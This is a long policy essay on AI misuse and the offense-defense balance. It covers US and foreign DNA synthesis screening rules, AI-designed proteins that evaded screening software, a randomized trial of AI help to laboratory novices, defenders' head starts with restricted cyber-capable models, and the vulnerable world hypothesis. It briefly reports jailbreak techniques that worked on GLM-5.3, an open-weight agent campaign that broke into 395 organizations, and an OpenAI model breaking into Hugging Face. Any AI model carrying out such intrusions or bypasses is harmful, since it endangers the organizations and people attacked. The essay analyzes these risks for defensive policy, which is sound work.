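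Some American DNA manufacturers want a law that would bind their competitors too. In June 2026 their leaders joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

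US suppliers long screened orders voluntarily. A 2024 federal framework aimed to make government-funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, but it relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements that they did so, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days. The White House published one on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

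The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The standards agency NIST will test the screening software. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

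The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one. Until a law passes, a future president can revise the policy, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

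Outside experts mostly welcome the change. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays their comments from a news story in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories could still be misused. She considers screening one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

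Rules elsewhere are at different stages, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe.

| Place | Screening rules |
|---|---|
| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | A bill would require screening but has stalled over other provisions |
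| China and India | No national policy, though China's largest suppliers say they follow the industry's own standards |

An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to fill part of the gap. US customers buy roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to them. They estimate this could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate seems too high for the November policy, because suppliers need approval only to serve federally funded customers.

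*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets, which are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first target could still leave nearly a fifth of suppliers without this screening. Those suppliers matter more than their number suggests, because a person intent on misuse would probably seek them out.

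### The gap that AI exposed in screening software

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could defeat some of this screening. The researchers used freely available protein-design tools to create altered versions of known harmful proteins on a computer. Four developers of screening software then tested their products against these versions. The products failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

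Before publishing the problem, the team spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers and software developers, who distributed a fix worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. After the fix, each product missed only a few percent of the altered proteins. An independent body now holds the most sensitive data, and researchers have to apply to see it.

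Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the project's leader, deliberately copied the way software companies handle zero-days. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he imagines screening tools that update regularly in the background, as Windows does. The comparison holds in some respects. The researchers warned the people who could fix the flaw before telling the public, and a few developers then fixed it for many suppliers at once. Laboratories and the public did not have to install anything.

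Screening may even have an advantage over ordinary software. If screening updates run only on computers that suppliers and their contractors control, attackers can't study them as easily as software patches.

But the improved screening still misses a few percent, whereas a good software patch removes a flaw completely. Developers will probably have to keep updating the screening as design tools improve, as with antivirus software. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting harmful proteins nobody has created yet will be a significant challenge.

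Defenders' work is also harder to check in biology. Firefox's developers can test whether a patch works, but the Microsoft team worked entirely in simulation, so nobody knows how many of its altered proteins would actually have been harmful. Making the proteins to find out could create the danger that screening is supposed to prevent.

The biggest difference is that a software patch removes the flaw from the computer itself, while a screening update leaves people just as vulnerable to a disease. They still depend on every supplier to refuse dangerous orders. The Microsoft project therefore shows that defenders can repair screening quickly, but not that they could protect people quickly if a dangerous order got through.

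*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a later, harder test of four updated software products. Two performed robustly without further changes, exceeding the 2024 US framework's requirements, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still says new methods are urgently needed, because this kind of software screens proteins by sequence rather than function.

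Other specialists also expect the current approach to weaken. The developers of the free screening system think screening may keep the means to cause a pandemic out of most people's hands for many years, but that progress in protein design will gradually undermine it. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar prediction about screening against fixed lists and says it wants the government to add AI to the screening.

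Google DeepMind has also tried hiding a watermark in AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes this as a proof of concept that could give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. The watermark would help only with proteins from tools that add it.

### Practical skill as a barrier

These defenses are slow and incomplete, but as Tabarrok observed, biological attacks have remained very rare while sequencing costs fell. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no confirmed casualties. Letters containing a biological agent killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army research laboratory.

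These cases suggest that an attacker needs skills that are hard to learn from a book. Laboratory workers learn them by watching others and by repeating procedures until they work. If this practical skill is the main barrier, a model that knows more biology than most experts may still be of little use to a novice.

The best direct test of this idea is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

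Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, without instruction from staff. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62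 times.

The need for practical skill probably explains part of this modest result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn from video than from text. The models also gave wrong advice about materials, and a novice could not easily tell that it was wrong. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

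The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial could also overstate the danger, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But it could understate the danger because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. The trial also did not test people who already have laboratory skills. Bengio and colleagues report continuing disagreement about whether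 AI mainly helps such people work faster or enables novices to do what they otherwise couldn't.

Past attacks are also too rare for the record to reveal a modest increase in danger. If the world could expect one serious biological attack every 20 years, and AI made such attacks 1.4 times as frequent, the average gap would shrink to about 14 years. At 2.6 times, the upper end of the trial's range, the gap would be about 8 years. A few years without an attack would be normal in either case. A single attack could do more harm than all the software flaws exploited in a year.

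### What developers have concluded since

AI developers had become more cautious before the trial began. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. A month later, participants in the trial were using models from the same series.

The trial does not contradict Anthropic's decision. Anthropic was saying that it lacked evidence of safety, and the trial's results are consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success at a typical task. But the trial is evidence against the stronger claim that mid-2025 models had removed the main obstacles for novices.

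Developers now treat their newest models as more dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

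Outsiders can't easily check these judgments. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report their results in varying detail, or withhold them as sensitive. Most evaluations also test one AI tool at a time, although a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether these tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A larger trial with current models would provide better evidence, but it would take time. Hong's participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Vaccine factories and better ventilation take years to build, so governments would have to start paying for them before a trial could show how dangerous the latest models are.

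## Giving defenders a head start

Preparing for a dangerous capability can take months or years, so defenders do better if they start preparing before attackers have the capability. Premise 4 requires only that defenders get each new capability no later than attackers do. In 2026 several AI developers went further and gave selected defenders a head start by letting them use a model before most attackers could.

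Attackers have often learned of individual software flaws before defenders. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, cites RAND's finding that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after somebody privately discovered them. AI developers who give a new model to software makers first are trying to give defenders the head start instead.

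### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the time widely available models take to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely.

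Toner thinks such proposals would fail because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, even as the best model gets more expensive. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon required less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

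Defenders get more time to prepare when developers delay the spread of a capability or researchers forecast it sooner. Forecasting may help more with defenses that take a long time to put in place. A government that learned in January what models would be able to do in June would gain five months to prepare, without developers having to withhold a model from anyone.

Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't need AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability while taking its spread as given. This can mean avoiding an attack, defending against it or remedying the damage. Against targeted phishing, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, let only a few people open sensitive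 files, and mix false documents with real ones to mislead a thief. Some adaptation happens by itself, but the paper points out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of deliberate measures, namely speed limits and safety campaigns.

### How long a head start has to be

A head start protects a given machine from a given flaw only if

H > F + R + I

Here H is the length of the head start, F is the time defenders take to find the flaw, R is the time to verify and fix it, and I is the time to install the patch on that machine.

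Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7, 2026. Sixty-three days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. The defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

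Repair took longer. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, which presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. The table adds those two weeks to three of the installation times from the chapter on malware to show the last day on which defenders could find a flaw and still install the patch before the head start ended. The last column uses a head start of 143 days, roughly the time until a comparable open-weight model came out.

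| Installation time | Fixing and installing | Last day to find the flaw, with 63 days | With 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (nearly all Chrome users, 2009) | 35 days | Day 28 | Day 108 |
| 43 days (Verizon's median) | 57 days | Day 6 | Day 86 |
| 87 days (Moody's median) | 101 days | Already too late | Day 42 |

So 63 days was long enough for software that updates itself, but too short for many organizations that install patches by hand. Even 143 days leaves many of them exposed, because half of all repairs take longer than the median. The table also assumes that somebody verifies each flaw immediately, although maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

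The customary 90-day wait before publishing a flaw is also longer than the head start defenders had. A vendor that learned of a flaw on April 7 and took all 90 days to fix it would have finished on July 6, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

Other developers have allowed much less time. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and withheld its weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Writing a patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, so a two-week head start leaves no time to install it. A head start that short mainly helps companies that run their own software and can fix every copy at once.

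Defenders might keep a permanent lead if they got every new model first, since they would always be searching for flaws with a better model than the attackers had. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. But the head start has to be long enough to finish repairs after every release. With a five-month head start, defenders would finish in time if repairs took four months, but if repairs took six, attackers would have a month to exploit the flaws that each new model can find.

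### Which attackers safeguards hold back

Some defenders kept their head start after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, because the model's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. A criminal who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack should therefore get less help than a software maker got in Project Glasswing. Eighteen days before the launch, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models.

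Some evidence suggests that the safeguards stop unsophisticated attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques for getting past safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their test also can't show how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled team with months to spend.

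Safeguards do not delay an attacker who has a comparable model of their own. According to the RUSI commentary, the Chinese security company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. An attacker might also steal a model. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

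For everyone else, the delay lasts until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. Z.ai's two-week wait ended around August 28, 143 days after April 7. Safeguards may therefore have more than doubled the head start over ordinary criminals while adding little or nothing against the best-equipped governments. The longer head start is still worth having because criminals are far more numerous, but it helps least against the attackers most able to disrupt a country's power or water.

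Even ordinary attackers may not have had to wait for a model like Mythos Preview. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security firm Aisle said in June that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

### How long leads last

Most estimates put open-weight models 4 to 10 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for two models released in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One of the two was GLM-5.2, released in June, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, likewise found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

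Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI puts the current lag at six to seven months. That figure compares the best open-weight model available in October, GLM-5.3, with closed models from March and April. But attackers could already download GLM-5.3 in late August. It scores slightly above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, so defenders' head start at GPT-5.4's level lasted between five and six months.

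GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, no open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview by late October, more than six months after its release. Fasano and colleagues, however, treat the two models as similarly capable because each can build a complete attack by itself. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

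The measured lag can also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers abilities in general, finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, possibly because developers can train their models for the public tests. Real networks are more like private tests, so defenders may have somewhat longer than the public scores suggest.

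Even after an open-weight model is released, some attackers can't afford to use it fully. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK cost about $100,000 in July 2026. If attacks got cheaper as fast as benchmark scores, the same attack would cost about $7,700 a year later, and an attacker with $1,000 would have to wait nearly 22 months to afford it.

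Many attacks are already much cheaper than that. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the average cost fell from $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their experiments with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, but each successful attack on a new version then cost about $1,000 in computing. For such attacks, how long open-weight models take to catch up matters much more than the price of running them.

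Controls on large computers wouldn't add many years either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

For biology, a lead of this length is far too short. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people make biological weapons. AISI did not test how far open-weight models lagged in biology, but if the lag was the same as in cybersecurity that year, a comparable open-weight model would have appeared between November 2025 and March 2026. The new American rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027. To have them in force by the time such a model appeared, governments would have had to start at least a year and a half earlier than they did, and only a good forecast could have prompted them to do so.

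### When publishing helps defenders more

Withholding a model gives defenders time, but it also denies them information they could use to build defenses. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models because it feared that people would mass-produce fake text. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for openness. They said that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding GPT-2 back was futile.

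Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether the comparison with software holds. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which they call a "Goldilocks zone". Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, if an effective remedy exists, and if they can spread it easily.

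Software flaws meet these conditions well. Attackers can often find a flaw without help, while the software's maker can usually fix it completely within weeks and send out the patch over the internet. Other fields meet the conditions less well. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Owners could fix this completely only by giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research favors attackers even more, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

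Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would resemble these harder cases because it exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognizing people by their voices. Software that detects fakes might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and a phone company would have to monitor private calls to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

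Since then, AI has changed the software case that Shevlane and Dafoe used as their favorable example. Publishing a fix is more dangerous because more attackers can turn it into an attack, but secrecy is also less useful because more of them can find flaws unaided. Patches still work, though maintainers now struggle to write them as fast as reports arrive.

Individual flaws have also become harder to keep secret. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports one programmer's discovery that an AI agent could find a secret flaw from little more than a rumor of what it was about. In October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, and planned to release the patch before announcing the flaw. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dan Lorenc had heard only that something was coming, but said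 his team found the same flaw that night. He later shipped the fix early, and the flaw became public more than six hours ahead of schedule.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit PHP flaws 12 hours before the fix. A plan that relies on keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is unlikely to work if attackers can find the flaw overnight from a hint.

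### The dispute over restricted release

The best argument for restriction is that a developer can loosen it later but can't take back an open release. A mistaken restriction delays defenders' access by some months. But once the weights are public, as AISI points out, the developer permanently loses the chance to improve the safeguards or ban users.

Attackers have already used open-weight models to do large-scale harm. Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign, begun on August 31, in which one person directed several hundred AI agents running on a cheap open-weight model. The agents broke into 395 organizations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries through two flaws that had become public four days before. The head start of the previous months did not protect these victims, who would have had to patch within days.

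But restriction also shuts out defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers need these tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks such successes are overstated. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

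Developers could answer part of this objection by admitting more defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can be vetted once and then search the program for flaws on behalf of millions of users. Vetting every school and clinic would be much harder, and each new account would give an impostor another chance to get in.

Countries that rely on restricted models depend on a few foreign companies. The RUSI commentary warns that a change in prices, safety rules or export controls could cut off British defenders, who might also have to show sensitive code to a foreign company. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. The commentary recommends using the best commercial models for most work and building British systems, largely from open-source software, for the most sensitive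 work.

Permanent restriction would take even more effort. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even these efforts were feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

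Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, questions whether defenders needed the head start in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally dangerous. In late October, after a run of serious flaws and break-ins that some experts called "Black October", he wrote that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, attribute the unusual number of incidents to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them.

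Lambert's comparison does not account for defenders' head start, however one interprets October. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview for almost five months and had fixed hundreds in Firefox alone. In April, attackers would still have had those flaws to exploit. A mild September is therefore weak evidence that an open release in April would have been mild, and might even be a sign that the head start worked.

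The US government has also begun to influence releases. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for giving it access to top models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. But The Next Web reports that the framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, the only kind that a developer could not withdraw after release if the government ordered it to.

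## How many failures defenders can afford

Even a long head start won't stop every attack. Premise 5 is that society can bear the attacks that succeed and will learn from them. That has been true of most computer crime, but may not be true of an attack that could kill millions of people, especially if AI lets many more people attempt one.

### Learning from losses

People usually make a technology safer by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving the next one. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* (2026) points out that this isn't safe with potentially catastrophic AI systems or biotechnology. Computer security improved largely through losses. For example, antivirus companies got their signatures from the first infections, and worms led Microsoft to promote automatic updates.

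People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives two examples from nuclear weapons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists could correct that mistake, but nobody would have been left to correct a mistake about the atmosphere.

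Defenders also can't learn from losses they don't know about. A thief who copies a database leaves the original in place, and a fraud victim may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

Defenders also need time to learn from an attack. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares attackers and defenders to rivals in an ecosystem, which tend to stay in balance if conditions change slowly compared with how fast they adapt. A large, rapid shift can let one side dominate. Suppose defenders take a year to learn. If attackers' abilities double every two years, attackers will be about 1.4 times as capable by the time defenders respond. If their abilities double every three months, they will be 16 times as capable.

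Defenders can discover some weaknesses without first suffering a loss. Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme, and Microsoft's team found the gap in DNA screening without an attack. But testers find only the dangers they think to look for. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, hadn't thought to question their assumption about lithium.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

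If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten attempts each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If defenders then halve each attempt's chance of success, but AI lets ten times as many people try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 39 percent.

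| Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% |

If attempts rise tenfold, defenders have to cut the share that succeed to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of successes from rising. The chance of at least one success matters a great deal when one success would be a catastrophe, but it hardly matters for fraud, where criminals already succeed every day.

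*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that attempts to misuse AI would increase as society used AI more. Criminals also use electricity and computers, because avoiding a general-purpose technology eventually becomes harder than using it. Wider use alone would not raise n, since a criminal who switches to AI may commit no more crimes than before. The number of attempts rises if AI reduces the resources each attempt takes or lets new people try.

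The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't when many targets run the same software. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year of being shut down by an attack, and the attacks are independent, about ten hospitals close each year and their neighbors can take the patients. But suppose all 1,000 rely on one program, and attackers have a 1 percent chance per year of finding a flaw that shuts them all down. The average is still ten closures a year, but no hospital closes in 99 years out of 100, and all of them close in the other year. No neighboring hospital can then take the patients, and the earlier years without closures would have looked like evidence of good security.

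Shared AI models can have the same effect. If most banks screen payments with one model, a trick that fools it at one bank will probably work at the others. A hundred novice attackers who follow the same model's wrong advice may also all fail in the same way, so together they are little more likely to succeed than one of them alone. If a new version of the model corrects the advice, many of them could succeed at once.

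Attackers also differ in skill, so some can be dangerous even when the average success rate is low. If 99 attempts have no chance of succeeding and one has a 50 percent chance, the average is 0.5 percent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

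His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
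- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main thought experiment is called "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

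Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, he would have had to tell them why, spreading the secret. Others would eventually have worked it out anyway. A government could have closed physics departments, but the banned researchers would have wondered what the secret was. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after explosions had destroyed several cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance.

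Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If a few hundred of them each destroyed a city, the result would be devastation, even if they didn't coordinate and none of them could destroy civilization alone.

The damage an attack can do matters as much as how easy it is to carry out. If five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he expects it would probably destroy civilization within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

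Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes an opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which such a technology is extremely unlikely even if governance stays as it is. He sees many possible positions in between.

One argument for a friendly world is that if there were a very easy route to mass destruction, it would already have occurred by chance. Nielsen answers that chance tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, while a person who understands the science can search in the right place. Expert intuition is also a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser who knew a lot about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

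Nielsen adds that vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. If he is right, defenders can make the world less vulnerable by changing such conditions before an attack.

### Motives, skill and policing

In a 2018 reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that the damage small groups can do has increased over time. He cited Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay disagrees, arguing that rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people a lone attacker can kill in a given time. Hanson's request for data is reasonable, but data on past weapons can't establish what a new one would do.

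The strongest reason for optimism is that very few people want to cause mass death. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a central estimate of a 0.15 percent chance each year that a lone attacker or very small group will cause an epidemic. The paper assumes that fewer than one in a million people with the necessary skills would try in a given year, and that between a third and two thirds of potential attackers would be caught or stopped.

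People who want to cause mass death often lack the skill, as the failures of Aum Shinrikyo suggest. Experts may also overestimate what novices can do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

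Attackers' incompetence does offer protection, but AI could weaken it without changing anyone's motives. Suppose 8,000 people want to cause a catastrophe and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If motive and skill are unrelated, about one person would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, about 80 people would.

Righetti estimates that the yearly risk would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent if AI taught many more people the laboratory skills and helped them plan, and nobody added further safeguards. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 3 to 18 percent. He is very unsure of these figures and considers anything from 0.15 to 13 percent plausible for the higher yearly risk. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower median estimate of 0.6 percent.

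Police can also stop attackers before any technical defense is needed. If they stop two thirds of the 100 attempts in the earlier example, the chance of at least one success falls from 39 to 15 percent. The threat of punishment also deters many criminals if they expect to get caught. After the 2001 letter attacks, the FBI took about seven years to name the scientist it held responsible, who had already died.

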